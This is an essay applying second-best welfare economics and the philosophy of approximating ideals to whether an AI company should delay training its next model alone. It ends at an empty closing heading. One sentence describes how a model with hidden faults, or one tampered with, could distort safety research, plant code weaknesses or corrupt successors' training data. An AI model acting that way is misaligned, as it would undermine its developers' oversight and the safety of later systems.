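# The theory of the second best and unilateral restraint in AI development

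## The question and the terms it needs

The theory of the second best is a result in welfare economics that two economists proved in 1956. It shows that if one condition of the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the remaining conditions may no longer be desirable. The economists had taxes, tariffs and monopolies in mind. Philosophers later applied the idea to questions of justice, and it also bears on whether a company building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should exercise restraint when its competitors do not.

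Suppose a company plans to start training its next AI model in November. Its security staff think a determined thief could copy the finished model, and its researchers cannot yet tell how reliably the model will behave. Two more months of work would help with both problems. The company's leaders believe everyone in the field ought to take those two months, and they would gladly do so if everyone else did, but they expect their rivals to start on time.

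Whether the company should wait depends first on the empirical question of whether the outcome would be worse if it waited alone. If so, there is a separate moral question of whether the company may go ahead, and on what terms.

The empirical question concerns the outcome for everyone the technology affects, not just the company's shareholders. Answering it means comparing what would happen if the company waited with what would happen if it started in November, including what its rivals would do in each case. The comparison excludes a future in which everyone waits, however attractive, because nobody in the company can choose it. Most of the difficulty is in predicting what the rivals would do if the company waited. They might pick up the customers and engineers who leave the slower company, take no notice, or feel some pressure to wait too.

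Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better for itself by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone cooperated than if none did. That explains why a company would be tempted to start on time. It leaves the empirical question open, because a company that waits alone and suffers for it may still leave the rest of the world better off.

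If waiting alone does make things worse, that still isn't enough to justify carrying on as planned, partly because the company has other options. It could wait two weeks instead of two months, or start in November with half the engineers moved to security work. We can infer little about either option from evidence that the two-month wait would do harm. Even someone who judges actions purely by their results would want to compare all of these options.

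Many people also think that some acts are wrong even when refusing to do them leaves the world worse off. Exposing strangers to serious danger without their agreement is plausibly one of these acts. If training a poorly protected model is another, a rival's willingness to do it does not obviously make it acceptable. Waiting does harm in this story because the rivals choose not to wait when they could, and each of them may be justifying that choice by pointing to the company, just as the company points to them.

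Answering no to the empirical question would not settle the matter either. A company that waits while others don't might help a little but ruin itself, and philosophers disagree about how much anyone must give up to make up for what others fail to do.

### How companies build frontier models, and how many do

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use. A model that meets this definition this year may not meet it next year. Lawmakers wanted a more stable criterion and chose the amount of computation used in training. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

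The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building such a model. Developers first gather and clean an immense body of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called "weights", to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Finally, they combine it with filters, tools and an interface and deploy the whole system. For practical purposes the weights are the model, so anyone who steals a copy of them has the model.

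Release means making the model available to people outside the company, either as weights that anyone can download or through a connection that the company controls. "Deployment" is a looser word that can also describe a model used only inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern their own use of AI, found that in most cases the term could cover more than public or commercial release.

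Pretraining used to account for most of the progress from one model to the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains now come increasingly from post-training and from giving a model more computing power when it is used. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises concerns about how this shift affects laws based on the scale of pretraining. The shift similarly complicates voluntary restraint, since a company that postpones its next pretraining run can keep improving its existing models.

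Few companies work at the frontier, though the exact number depends on how the frontier is defined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection, includes companies that train models from scratch or significantly extend existing ones, and excludes the many that only build on another company's system. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number small. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a document describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models.

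A broader sample of frontier models includes more developers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, samples 164 frontier models that appeared in 2025, 79 of them from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. It reports a concentration index of about 490 for developers. On the usual scale for such an index, a single producer would score 10,000 and about twenty producers of equal size would score 490.

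Fewer companies compete at the very top, and they are close together. In November 2026, a new model from the American company Anthropic overtook one from Google on an index that both companies cite, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind American ones. Amodei is an interested party, but if these estimates are roughly right, two months is a large part of anyone's lead, and several companies are close enough to replace one that stops.

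### What holding back can mean

A developer exercises unilateral restraint when it pauses, slows or safeguards its own work without matching action by its rivals. Restraint is conditional when it begins, continues or ends depending on what rivals do. Anthropic's safety policy moved towards conditional commitments in 2026. Both kinds of restraint can apply at different stages of a model's life. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, lists the conditions for halting deployment separately from those for halting development.

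The most drastic form of restraint is not training the model. This prevents anyone from stealing or misusing it, but the company also gives up any revenue or knowledge the model would have brought.

Delaying training is a milder form of restraint. In November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Sambad English reported in *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* that smaller research projects continued in the meantime. Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if its safety and security progress by January was not good enough. The delay counts as unilateral because this condition depended on Anthropic's progress, not on what rivals did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a temporary slowdown earlier in the year, also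 to let monitoring and security catch up.

A company can also finish a model and not release it. Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models, saying they did not yet meet its standards. Withholding a model keeps it from outsiders who would misuse it, unless someone steals the weights, but the company loses sales. The company can still use the model itself.

Because of that gap, limits on internal use count as a separate form of restraint. A company's most valuable use of a strong model may be to help build the next one. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that several recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have been used inside those companies before their public release. A model can also do harm before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) points out that a model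 with hidden faults, or one that an intruder has tampered with, could distort safety research, insert weaknesses into code or corrupt its successors' training data.

Researchers disagree about what internal deployment covers. The common definition covers only systems that nobody outside the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues instead define it by what the model does, including any model that carries out "privileged tasks" such as AI research or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can buy the same model. Their definition suits the question of restraint better, because a model on public sale can still speed up its maker's research. Anthropic limited internal use of one model while testing continued, and said it would experiment with a 14-day wait before newly trained models that advance its capabilities help develop more powerful ones. Amodei proposed that a legal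 rule start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The last form is devoting staff, money or computing power to safeguards. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, by Mathur's account, and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring each company to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety work, with auditors checking the allocation. Such measures need not impose a fixed delay, though they can divert engineers from work on the next model. Some of the spending may pay for itself if customers prefer a system that behaves reliably.

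The answer to the empirical question can depend on the form of restraint. A company that withholds a release may lose customers to a rival without slowing its own research. Postponing training takes away research time, but the company may lose no customers for months. A company that keeps its best model in-house and uses it to develop a successor looks restrained from the outside but may be accelerating.

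### First best, second best and full compliance

The first best is the best outcome available when every condition of the optimum can be met. In the November example, the leaders think this is the outcome in which every developer takes the two months. The second best is the best outcome available when at least one of those conditions cannot be met, here because some rival will start on time. Although the everyday phrase suggests a close runner-up, the second best need not resemble the first best. In the example, it is the best of the outcomes in which at least one developer does not wait, and the careful company may or may not be waiting in it.

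Economists usually study obstacles that nobody can be blamed for. The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* mentions returns to scale, which describe how costs change as production grows. A company has to treat a rival's decision to press on as a fact when it plans, but the rival could decide differently.

Political philosophers have terms for that difference, most of them from John Rawls, the American author of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls worked out his principles for a society in which "Everyone is presumed to act justly" (quoted in *Ideal and nonideal theory*, 2015, an entry in a reference work on his thought). The assumption that everyone does what the principles require is called full compliance. Nonideal theory is the part of moral and political philosophy that drops this assumption. Ismael (2016), in *A Philosopher of Science Looks at Idealization in Political Theory*,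 describes nonideal theory as dealing with what happens when people do not fully comply. Rawls's ideal theory also assumes favourable circumstances, as May (2021) notes in *Why Strict Compliance?*, so nonideal theory has to cover unfavourable circumstances as well as noncompliance.

The November company faces both problems. Its rivals will not wait, and nobody in the field yet knows how to make the model reliably safe, which would be true even if every developer behaved perfectly. The term "compliance" also assumes there is a principle to comply with. There may be no law requiring the two-month wait, and a rival may sincerely think its safeguards are already good enough. Anyone who calls that rival non-compliant is taking the company's side in a dispute about what safety requires.

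A remaining question is whether any real developer would hold back if everyone else did. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on others continuing development. The other two would still hold under full compliance, so anyone persuaded by them does not regard a pause as part of the first best.

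In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noticed the ambiguity and asked Amodei to say so if he thinks an indefinite pause would be desirable provided that all relevant parties joined. Mowshowitz guessed that Amodei does not think this. Amodei does seem to favor a slower pace if others join, since his essay asks for legislation that would limit the speed of every frontier developer in the country while Anthropic takes some first steps alone. Anthropic may therefore be in the November company's position on slowing down but not on stopping.

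## A polluting monopoly: the second-best theorem

The leaders of the November company know what they would do if every developer waited. They need to know whether that is any guide to what they should do when some developers won't wait. Economists have studied a question of the same form about taxes, and the easiest case to work through is a polluting factory with no competitors.

The standard economic remedy for pollution is a tax on each unit of output equal to the damage that unit does. The American economist James Buchanan pointed out in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969) that such a tax can lower welfare when the polluter is a monopolist. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why.

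Suppose buyers will pay P = 10 − Q per unit when Q units are on sale. Each unit costs the maker 2 to produce and does damage of 3 to the neighbours, so its full cost is 5. Welfare here means the output's value to buyers minus its full cost, which is 5Q − Q²/2. This leaves out taxes and subsidies, since they only move money between the maker and the public. Welfare reaches its maximum of 12.5 at Q = 5, where the last unit's value to buyers equals its full cost.

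Competing firms would drive the price down to their own cost of 2 and sell 8 units, which is 3 too many. A tax of 3 raises their cost to 5 and reduces output to the optimum.

A monopolist must lower its price on every unit to sell more. Its profit is (8 − Q) × Q, which is highest at Q = 4. It ignores the harm to its neighbours, but by limiting output to keep its price up, it has already cut pollution by more than the tax would have. Adding the tax changes its profit to (5 − Q) × Q, and it produces only 2.5 units. A subsidy of 2 per unit would instead raise output to the optimum.

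| Market and policy | Output | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, no tax | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Competition, tax of 3 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Monopoly, no tax | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Monopoly, tax of 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 9.375 |
| Monopoly, subsidy of 2 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |

If a government facing the untaxed monopoly introduces either the pollution tax or competition alone, welfare falls from 12, to 9.375 with the tax or 8 with competition. Introducing both reaches the optimum. So does the subsidy, though it means paying a polluter that already earns a monopoly profit. This measure of welfare doesn't account for any unfairness in this, because it adds up gains regardless of who receives them.

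These results depend on the size of the damage. If it were 4 per unit, the monopolist's untaxed output would be optimal and the best tax would be zero. If it were 6, the optimal output would be 2 units. The full tax of 6 would then raise welfare from 0 to 1.5, and a tax of 4 would raise it to 2. *Market Structure and Externalities*, a section of a microeconomics textbook, makes the general point that an uncompetitive market may pollute more or less than the optimum, whereas a competitive one always pollutes too much.

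The American cement industry resembles Buchanan's case. Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* describes it as highly concentrated and as one of the country's largest manufacturing sources of carbon emissions. In *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2012) compared several ways of regulating those emissions and found that charging firms for the full damage lowered welfare, while designs that accounted for market power and foreign competition could raise it. This isn't a clean test of Buchanan's argument, because part of the loss came from emissions that moved to unregulated producers abroad. In the journal version, Fowlie and colleagues wrote more cautiously that market power and foreign competition "can" cause such losses.

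### From special cases to a theorem

Buchanan applied a result that was already thirteen years old, and economists had been finding instances of it for much longer. *Theory of Second Best* traces the idea to the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who wrote about free trade and protection at the start of the twentieth century. Paul Samuelson discussed it in his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947).

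Jacob Viner's 1950 study of customs unions gave an especially clear example. Countries in a customs union abolish tariffs among themselves but keep them against everyone else, which looks like a step towards free trade. Suppose a distant producer sells cloth for 10 and a neighbour sells it for 12. A 50 per cent tariff raises these prices to 15 and 18, so the country buys from the distant producer. After a union with the neighbour, shoppers pay 12 for the neighbour's cloth and save 3. But the treasury loses 5 in revenue, and the country now pays 12 abroad for cloth that used to cost it 10. Viner called this switch to a more expensive supplier trade diversion. Richard Lipsey, then a doctoral student in London, proved that the union could still be worthwhile if the lower price led people to buy enough extra cloth.

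In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), Lipsey recalled reading another article on customs unions and realising that many economists, himself included, kept finding the same result without recognising how general it was. He and his colleague Kelvin Lancaster published *The General Theory of Second Best* in 1956. They took the name from James Meade, who, they noted, had studied several such problems in detail but had not developed a general theory. According to Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, the original article contains numerous misprints and errors in its proofs, which a 1973 version corrects.

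*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) reconstructs the main proof step by step. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the quantities of the n goods that an economy produces, and let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be the welfare they yield. Resources are limited, so only some combinations are possible, and the equation G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describes them. Fᵢ is the rate at which welfare rises as xᵢ increases, and Gᵢ is the rate at which that increase uses up resources.

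At the best possible combination, no small change can help. To find it, economists form the expression F − λG, in which λ, the Lagrange multiplier, measures how much welfare a little more of the resources would add. They then set its rate of change with respect to each quantity to zero:

Fᵢ − λGᵢ = 0, for every good i.

Dividing the condition for good i by the condition for good n gets rid of λ:

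Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ.

The left side is the amount of good n that people would accept in place of one unit of good i. The right side is the amount of good n that the economy could make by giving up that unit. If the two differed, shifting production from one good to the other would raise welfare. Lipsey and Lancaster called these equations the Paretian conditions.

Now suppose that a tax or a monopoly, which nobody can remove, keeps good 1 from meeting its condition:

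F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1.

If k is 1.1, for example, the price of good 1 stands 10 per cent too high relative to its cost. The best attainable combination has to respect this equation as well as the limit on resources, so the expression to maximise becomes

F − βG − μ(F₁/Fₙ − k × G₁/Gₙ).

Here β does the job that λ did, generally at a different value, and μ measures how much welfare would change if the new constraint gave way slightly. The condition for good i is now

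Fᵢ − βGᵢ − μHᵢ = 0,

where Hᵢ is the rate at which the expression in brackets changes as xᵢ increases. Written out, it is

Hᵢ = (FₙF₁ᵢ − F₁Fₙᵢ)/Fₙ² − k(GₙG₁ᵢ − G₁Gₙᵢ)/Gₙ².

The terms with two subscripts are the cross-partial terms. F₁ᵢ, for instance, is the change in the value of an extra unit of good 1 when there is slightly more of good i. It would be positive for printers and ink, and negative for two brands of tea. G₁ᵢ is the corresponding change on the side of production. Dividing by the condition for good n, as before, gives

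Fᵢ/Fₙ = (Gᵢ/Gₙ) × [1 + μHᵢ/(βGᵢ)] / [1 + μHₙ/(βGₙ)].

The old condition holds only if the two square brackets are equal, which requires Hᵢ/Gᵢ = Hₙ/Gₙ. There is generally no reason to expect this equality. Lipsey and Lancaster therefore concluded that once one condition fails, "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

The algebra reflects two effects of changing each quantity. The change has its own value and cost, as before, but it also affects the relation between goods 1 and n that the tax or monopoly distorts. Lancaster illustrated this, in a recollection that Gradoz quotes, with an economy that had a competitive sector, a monopoly that nobody could change and a second monopoly under regulation. The regulator would ordinarily set the second monopoly's price at the cost of producing one more unit, but Lancaster showed that it should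 generally set a higher price. If the two monopolies sell similar things, for example, a price at cost draws too many customers away from the first.

The proof also holds outside markets, because F can stand for any goal that depends on several competing quantities. Philosophers have since applied the theorem to political ideals.

### What does not follow

Some partial reforms still help. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, calculated an example with three goods that count equally towards welfare. X is untaxed, Y carries a permanent tax of 10 per cent, and the government chooses the tax on Z. The best tax on Z would be zero if Y were untaxed, but given the tax on Y it is about 4.6 per cent. Abolishing a tax on Z lowers welfare if the tax is below 9.6 per cent, but raises welfare if it is higher, such as 20 per cent. If the tax on Y is 100 per cent, the best tax on Z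 rises to about 26 per cent and the threshold above which abolishing it helps rises to 61 per cent.

This happens because the tax on Y drives buyers towards both X and Z. A small tax on Z sends some of them back to Y, which is a gain, and some on to X, which is a loss, but a smaller one at first. Lipsey needs three goods to get this result, because if Y and Z were the only goods, the government could tax Z at 10 per cent too and the two distortions would cancel out. Similarly, in the monopoly example, the right subsidy fully restores the first best.

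The theorem also leaves open which way to depart from the old rule. In Lipsey and Lancaster's tariff example, the answer depends on which goods are substitutes and which are consumed together. A small country produces X, imports Y and Z, and cannot change its duty on Z. As Lipsey summarises the result, the best duty on Y is higher than the duty on Z if people tend to consume Y together with X. The best duty on Y lies between zero and the duty on Z if Y is a substitute for both other goods. If people consume Y together with Z, the country should subsidise imports of Y.

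The theorem is also limited to ratios, the rates at which one good should give way to another, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*. The best attainable combination may still contain exactly the ideal amount of some good.

Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, calls the theorem "purely negative". It removes a reason for following the first-best rule without recommending another rule. In the November example, waiting two months is part of the first best. If a rival starts early, the company's best wait could be shorter than two months, the same or longer, depending on how the developers' choices interact. So we can't infer from the first best that the company should wait two months whatever its rivals do, nor can we infer that it should start on time.

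### When the old conditions survive

How the choices interact also determines whether the theorem applies at all. Two variables are separable when the effect of one on the outcome does not depend on the level of the other. The economists Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston argued that where parts of an economy are separable, a failure in one part is no reason to abandon first-best rules in the others. Their paper, *Welfare Economics and the Theory of Second Best*, circulated in 1962 and was published in a journal in 1965.

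If the value and cost of an extra unit of each good do not depend on the quantities of the others, every cross-partial term is zero. Hᵢ is then zero for every good except 1 and n, so any two of the remaining goods should still satisfy the original condition between them. The trade-off between one of those goods and good n can still shift, because the tax or monopoly distorts the trade-off between good 1 and good n. Hₙ is zero, and every other condition still holds, only if the value and cost of an extra unit of n are also constant.

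This explains why the tax on Y bears on the tax on Z in Lipsey's calculation with three goods, even though his measure of welfare simply adds up the value of each good. X is both the untaxed standard of comparison and one of the disturbed pair, and the goods compete for the same resources, so an additive measure of welfare is not enough to make policies separable.

Lipsey accepted Davis and Whinston's point in principle but replied that he knew of few, if any, demonstrated cases of separability. His reply is fair for national economies, where nearly everything competes for the same money and labour, but separability in a smaller system needs checking case by case. If a badly secured AI model added the same amount of danger whatever other companies did, a developer would still have reason to secure its model when its rivals were careless. But if the developer's delay sent customers and engineers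 to a careless rival, the two companies' choices would not be separable.

Later economists looked for reforms that are safe even without separability. The most influential result came from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees in 1971. *Reassessing the Diamond/Mirrlees Efficiency Theorem* (Hammond, 2000) explains that they considered a government that cannot redistribute income through lump-sum payments but can set a separate tax or subsidy on every good. Even at the second best, such a government should want production to be efficient, meaning that no reshuffling of inputs among producers could yield more of one good without less of another. The proof depends on what happens to firms' profits. Where the result holds, a good deal of ordinary economic advice still applies, including much of the case for freer trade.

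Other results are narrower. In the 1970s Tatsuo Hatta and others showed that cutting the highest tax to the level of the next highest raises welfare if the taxed good is a substitute for all the others and certain other conditions hold. Lipsey's example fits this pattern, since cutting the tax on Z from 20 per cent to 10 would help. Suranovic's *The Theory of the Second-Best* describes Jagdish Bhagwati's 1971 finding that a tariff can improve welfare when it offsets a distortion at home, but that a policy aimed directly at the distortion nearly always does better.

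A more practical approach is to count the side effects. *Second-Best Theory* (2017), a survey of the field's first sixty years, credits Arnold Harberger with bringing second-best reasoning into the evaluation of public programmes. His method is to take each market where the value of a unit differs from its full cost and multiply that gap by the change in output. In the monopoly example, the tax cuts output by 1.5 units, and the gap widens from 1 to 2.5 as output falls. The average gap is 1.75, so the loss is 1.75 × 1.5 = 2.625, which matches the fall from 12 to 9.375.

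### Are the boxes imaginary?

Richard Wagner, in *Welfare economics and second-best theory*, thinks second-best theory is a mistake. In 1922, when economists were sorting industries into those with increasing returns and those with decreasing returns, the historian John Clapham objected that nobody could say which industry belonged in which category. Wagner applies the same objection to the categories of second-best theory. In his view, classical economists used models to help them think about a policy and relied on judgement for whatever the model left out, while their successors argue about the model itself. He adds that the classical writers started from a presumption in favour of individual liberty, which modern welfare economics has dropped, so that no area of life is off limits to government.

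Much of the complaint about boxes is right, and Lipsey makes a similar one. His 2007 article lists nine kinds of departure from the perfect market, including price-setting firms, missing markets and costly information. Nobody has a model that contains most of them, so nobody can calculate the second best for a whole economy. Wagner is right to scorn anyone who claims to have derived the ideal tax on cement from such a calculation.

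A single counterexample refutes the rule that meeting one more condition of the optimum always helps, and the monopoly provides one without anyone measuring μ or Hᵢ for an actual economy. An economist who recommends the full pollution tax because it would be right under perfect competition is relying on a blackboard model too. Whether the tax suits a particular monopolist depends largely on prices, costs and damage in its own market, which people can at least try to estimate. The theorem doesn't affect Wagner's presumption in favour of liberty if that presumption rests on something other than the efficiency of perfect markets.

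Lipsey also denies that governments must solve for the whole economy before they act. Critics had read him that way, but he replied in 2017 that he would never have given policy advice if he believed it. He favours piecemeal improvements, worked out case by case from theory, evidence and a large amount of judgement. He agrees with Yew-Kwang Ng, whose theory of the "third best" deals with choosing when the second-best policy is unknown, that governments should tax heavy polluters without waiting to understand every other distortion in the economy.

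## Two pills on one prescription: approximating an ideal

A doctor prescribes two pills. Pill A controls a dangerous heart condition but has debilitating side effects, which pill B prevents. The pharmacy has only pill A in stock. The patient could make a serious mistake by assuming that because taking both pills is best, taking one must be better than taking none.

The case comes from *Utopophobia* (2019), a book by the American philosopher David Estlund. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, contrast it with a patient who has a sprained ankle and dry eyes, and a prescription for an ankle rub and eye drops. If the pharmacy has run out of drops, this patient should obviously still use the rub. With invented scores for the patient's health, the two cases look like this:

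| What the patient takes | Pills A and B | Rub and drops |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A, or only the rub | −2 | 2 |
| Only B, or only the drops | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 3 |

The rub adds 2 with or without the drops, so the two treatments are separable. The pills interact, because A adds 5 for a patient who is taking B and subtracts 2 for one who isn't. But a pill that interacts with another isn't always harmful alone. If the side effects were milder, A alone might score 1. It would still do more good alongside B, but the patient should take it even without B.

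Estlund named the patient's mistake the fallacy of approximation, the inference that an option is better merely because it more closely resembles the ideal. The fallacy doesn't always involve side effects. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen imagined someone who prefers red wine to white but would rather drink either than a mixture. The mixture resembles red wine more than white wine does, but only in a way that has little to do with taste.

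### From wine to political ideals

Political ideals tend to be lists, and when a society can't achieve everything on the list, achieving as much of it as possible may not be best. Avishai Margalit discussed this difficulty in *Ideals and Second Best* (1983), and Robert Goodin made it familiar in 1995 with an example about a car. Your ideal is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none. You may well prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford has two of the ideal car's three features and the Mercedes has none. Goodin thought societies could face the same problem. We would like liberty, equality, fraternity and prosperity together, but perhaps a society could achieve the first three together only if it were very poor. As Wiens reports, Goodin concluded only that the best way of realising these values depends on circumstances, not that the values themselves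 should change.

Others raised the objection against theories that, like Rawls's, assume full compliance. *Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens 2015) lists Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit among those who took the theorem to mean that once such an assumption fails, we should not necessarily try to satisfy the theory's principles at all.

Räikkä (2000), in *The Problem of the Second Best*, pointed out that which option counts as closest to an ideal depends on how we describe the options. In Goodin's car example, the Ford is close to the Rolls-Royce if we describe the cars by age and colour, but the Mercedes is closer if we describe them by comfort and prestige. Goodin conceded that the problem arises mainly when people describe an ideal by its surface features instead of by what makes it valuable.

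Estlund wanted an account of the fallacy that did not rely on economics. He stated the assumption behind it as a principle called "Superset". The principle applies to any set of conditions that is valuable when all of them hold. If one situation meets every condition in the set that another meets, and at least one more, then it is more valuable. For the prescription, Superset implies that both pills are better than A alone, which is true, and that A alone is better than neither, which is false. It doesn't rank A alone against B alone, because neither includes the other.

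Such comparisons can be true, and for the rub and the drops they all are. Estlund's point is that it is a fallacy to infer them from the fact that each item belongs to a valuable set, since an item may contribute only when the others are present. The same mistake is possible with any package that is good as a whole, even if it is not an ideal.

Estlund still found ideals useful. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *A Little Bit Utopian?* (2013), he allowed that justice might not be something we should even approximate in unfortunate conditions. But he thought it worth knowing whether a proposal comes close to justice or settles for something else. An ideal can also help us see what is missing. Estlund suggested asking what the missing element would have contributed and then looking for a substitute, even one that takes us further from the ideal. His example was limits on campaign spending,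 which restrict speech but may restore some of the equal political influence that unequal wealth takes away. The subsidy in the monopoly example is also such a substitute, since it has no place in the first best of competition plus a tax.

### What the theorem supports

According to Hammerton and Patra, less of this follows from Lipsey and Lancaster's proof than philosophers have often supposed. Goodin credited Lipsey and Lancaster with showing that the second best necessarily differs from the first best in every respect, and Brennan wrote that it will in general violate all the original conditions. Lipsey and Lancaster proved only that we can't count on the remaining conditions to hold. Goodin and Brennan had some excuse, because Lipsey and Lancaster wrote in their own informal summary that reaching the second best means departing from every other condition. Wiens regards that summary as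 stronger than the proof.

The proof also assumes that value changes smoothly as the quantities change. A car's colour and the decision whether to take a pill don't vary smoothly, so the theorem doesn't cover Goodin's car or Estlund's pills. These are separate counterexamples to the same assumption, that getting closer to an ideal is always an improvement.

In *Assessing Ideal Theories*, Wiens also corrected a mistake about when the theorem applies. A theory like Rawls's derives principles from assumptions, such as that citizens have a sense of justice and that their society is isolated from others. The theorem applies when one of those principles goes unmet, whatever the reason, and not merely because an assumption is false. Real societies trade with one another, but if they could still satisfy all of Rawls's principles, the theorem would give them no reason to do otherwise.

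The theorem does not rule out an ideal as a long-term target. But Wiens thinks it undermines the common fallback claim that, even if we never reach the ideal, we do best by getting as near to it as possible. He sees two ways to defend a particular ideal as a target. Its supporters can study what keeps things as they are and show that the whole ideal is likely enough to come about. Or they can compare the attainable options directly and show that trying to approximate the ideal would produce the best of them. But once this comparison has shown which attainable option is best, its resemblance to the ideal gives us no further reason to choose it.

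In his later paper Wiens extended the theorem to the balance between values such as freedom, equality and security, but he also argued that it is more specific than philosophers had thought. Its characteristic warning arises only when something disturbs the balance between two of the things being traded off. A simple limit on the amount of one good is different. In the notation of the last section, suppose good 1 cannot exceed some quantity c. The expression to maximise becomes

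F − βG − μ(x₁ − c).

The last term depends only on x₁, so every other good keeps its original condition, Fᵢ − βGᵢ = 0. The old ratios between those goods still hold, though the quantities that satisfy them may change.

Wiens's own illustration of the warning does not quite work. He multiplies the levels of equality (e), freedom (f) and security (s) to get a society's value, and supposes they trade off so that f + e²s² = 1. The ideal balance is then f/s = 2se² between freedom and security, and f/e = 2es² between freedom and equality. He assumes the first condition fails and concludes that a society should not meet the second even though it could. But both conditions rearrange to f = 2e²s², so a society that fails the first must also fail the second. This does not affect the general proof, and Lipsey's example of three goods and a fixed tax shows what Wiens meant his to show.

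In the November company's case, a rival that starts on time fixes the rival's waiting time at zero, which limits an amount rather than disturbing a balance. The rule the company would follow if everyone cooperated is therefore still right: keep waiting until another week would do as much harm as good. The number of weeks it should wait under that rule may change. The company's problem has more in common with Estlund's pills than with the 1956 theorem.

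### When resemblance is a fair guide

People usually reason by approximation because they don't know exactly how the parts of a thing add up to its value. According to Hammerton and Patra, people pick out the features that seem relevant, rank the options by how similar they are to the ideal in those features, and treat that ranking as evidence of how good the options are. This evidence can be strong or weak. Weight is a fairly good guide to the price of gold jewellery, although fine craftsmanship sometimes matters more. It would be a poor guide for comparing a new gold coin with a bangle that Princess Diana wore.

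On this account, approximating an ideal is fine if each relevant feature adds value by itself and more of it is better. Pill A fails the first condition, since whether it helps depends on pill B. The Ford fails before these conditions apply, because it was less luxurious than the Mercedes and so was never closer to the Rolls-Royce in all the features that mattered to the buyer.

Hammerton and Patra also think that Estlund's principle is too narrow, because it covers only conditions that are met or unmet, not matters of degree. Suppose a financial adviser recommends putting $1,000 into a retirement fund because the government will match it, but you have only $900. If the government matches any contribution up to $1,000, you should pay in the $900. If it pays $1,000 only to people who contribute at least that much, your $900 earns nothing extra, and the adviser would have told you to keep it.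 Paying in $900 isn't a "superset" of paying in $500, but someone who does it just because $900 is close to $1,000 makes the same kind of mistake. A developer could make it too, by assuming that a six-week wait achieves three quarters of the benefit of an eight-week security project. If the project protects nothing until it is finished, the shorter wait may achieve much less.

Schwarz defends a more general link between closeness and value. He finds it plausible that the best attainable state is also the closest to the ideal if we describe the options only in terms of things that are good in themselves, the value of the whole is the sum of the values of these goods, and more of each good is always better. Without the last condition, the ideal amount of some good might be 7 while the best amount below 6 might be 2, even though 5 is closer to 7.

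This seems right when every good can increase together. When one must decrease for another to increase, someone has to decide how much of the first counts as the same distance as a given amount of the second. If they measure distance by value, the closest state is the best one by definition, and the claim no longer helps anyone choose. The claim also applies only to descriptions that list what is good in itself, which a two-month wait is not, since the company wants it for what it might prevent.

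Some philosophers go further and defend approximation as a default policy. They point out that critics sometimes claim only that resembling the ideal never guarantees value, which is true but rules out little, and sometimes claim that approximation often goes wrong in practice. The second claim would matter a great deal, but it needs evidence from real policies, and the critics have mostly offered examples about pills, cars and wine. The defenders add that planners can often deal with an interaction by treating the parts as one item, so that the patient takes both pills or neither. They also judge the policy over a series of reforms, in which people can learn and correct a bad step.

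This defence is reasonable for a government that controls health, education and employment together. It is weaker for the November company, which would have to treat "every developer waits" as a unit but controls only its own part. Learning from mistakes also requires mistakes that people can undo, and nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model.

### Which step first

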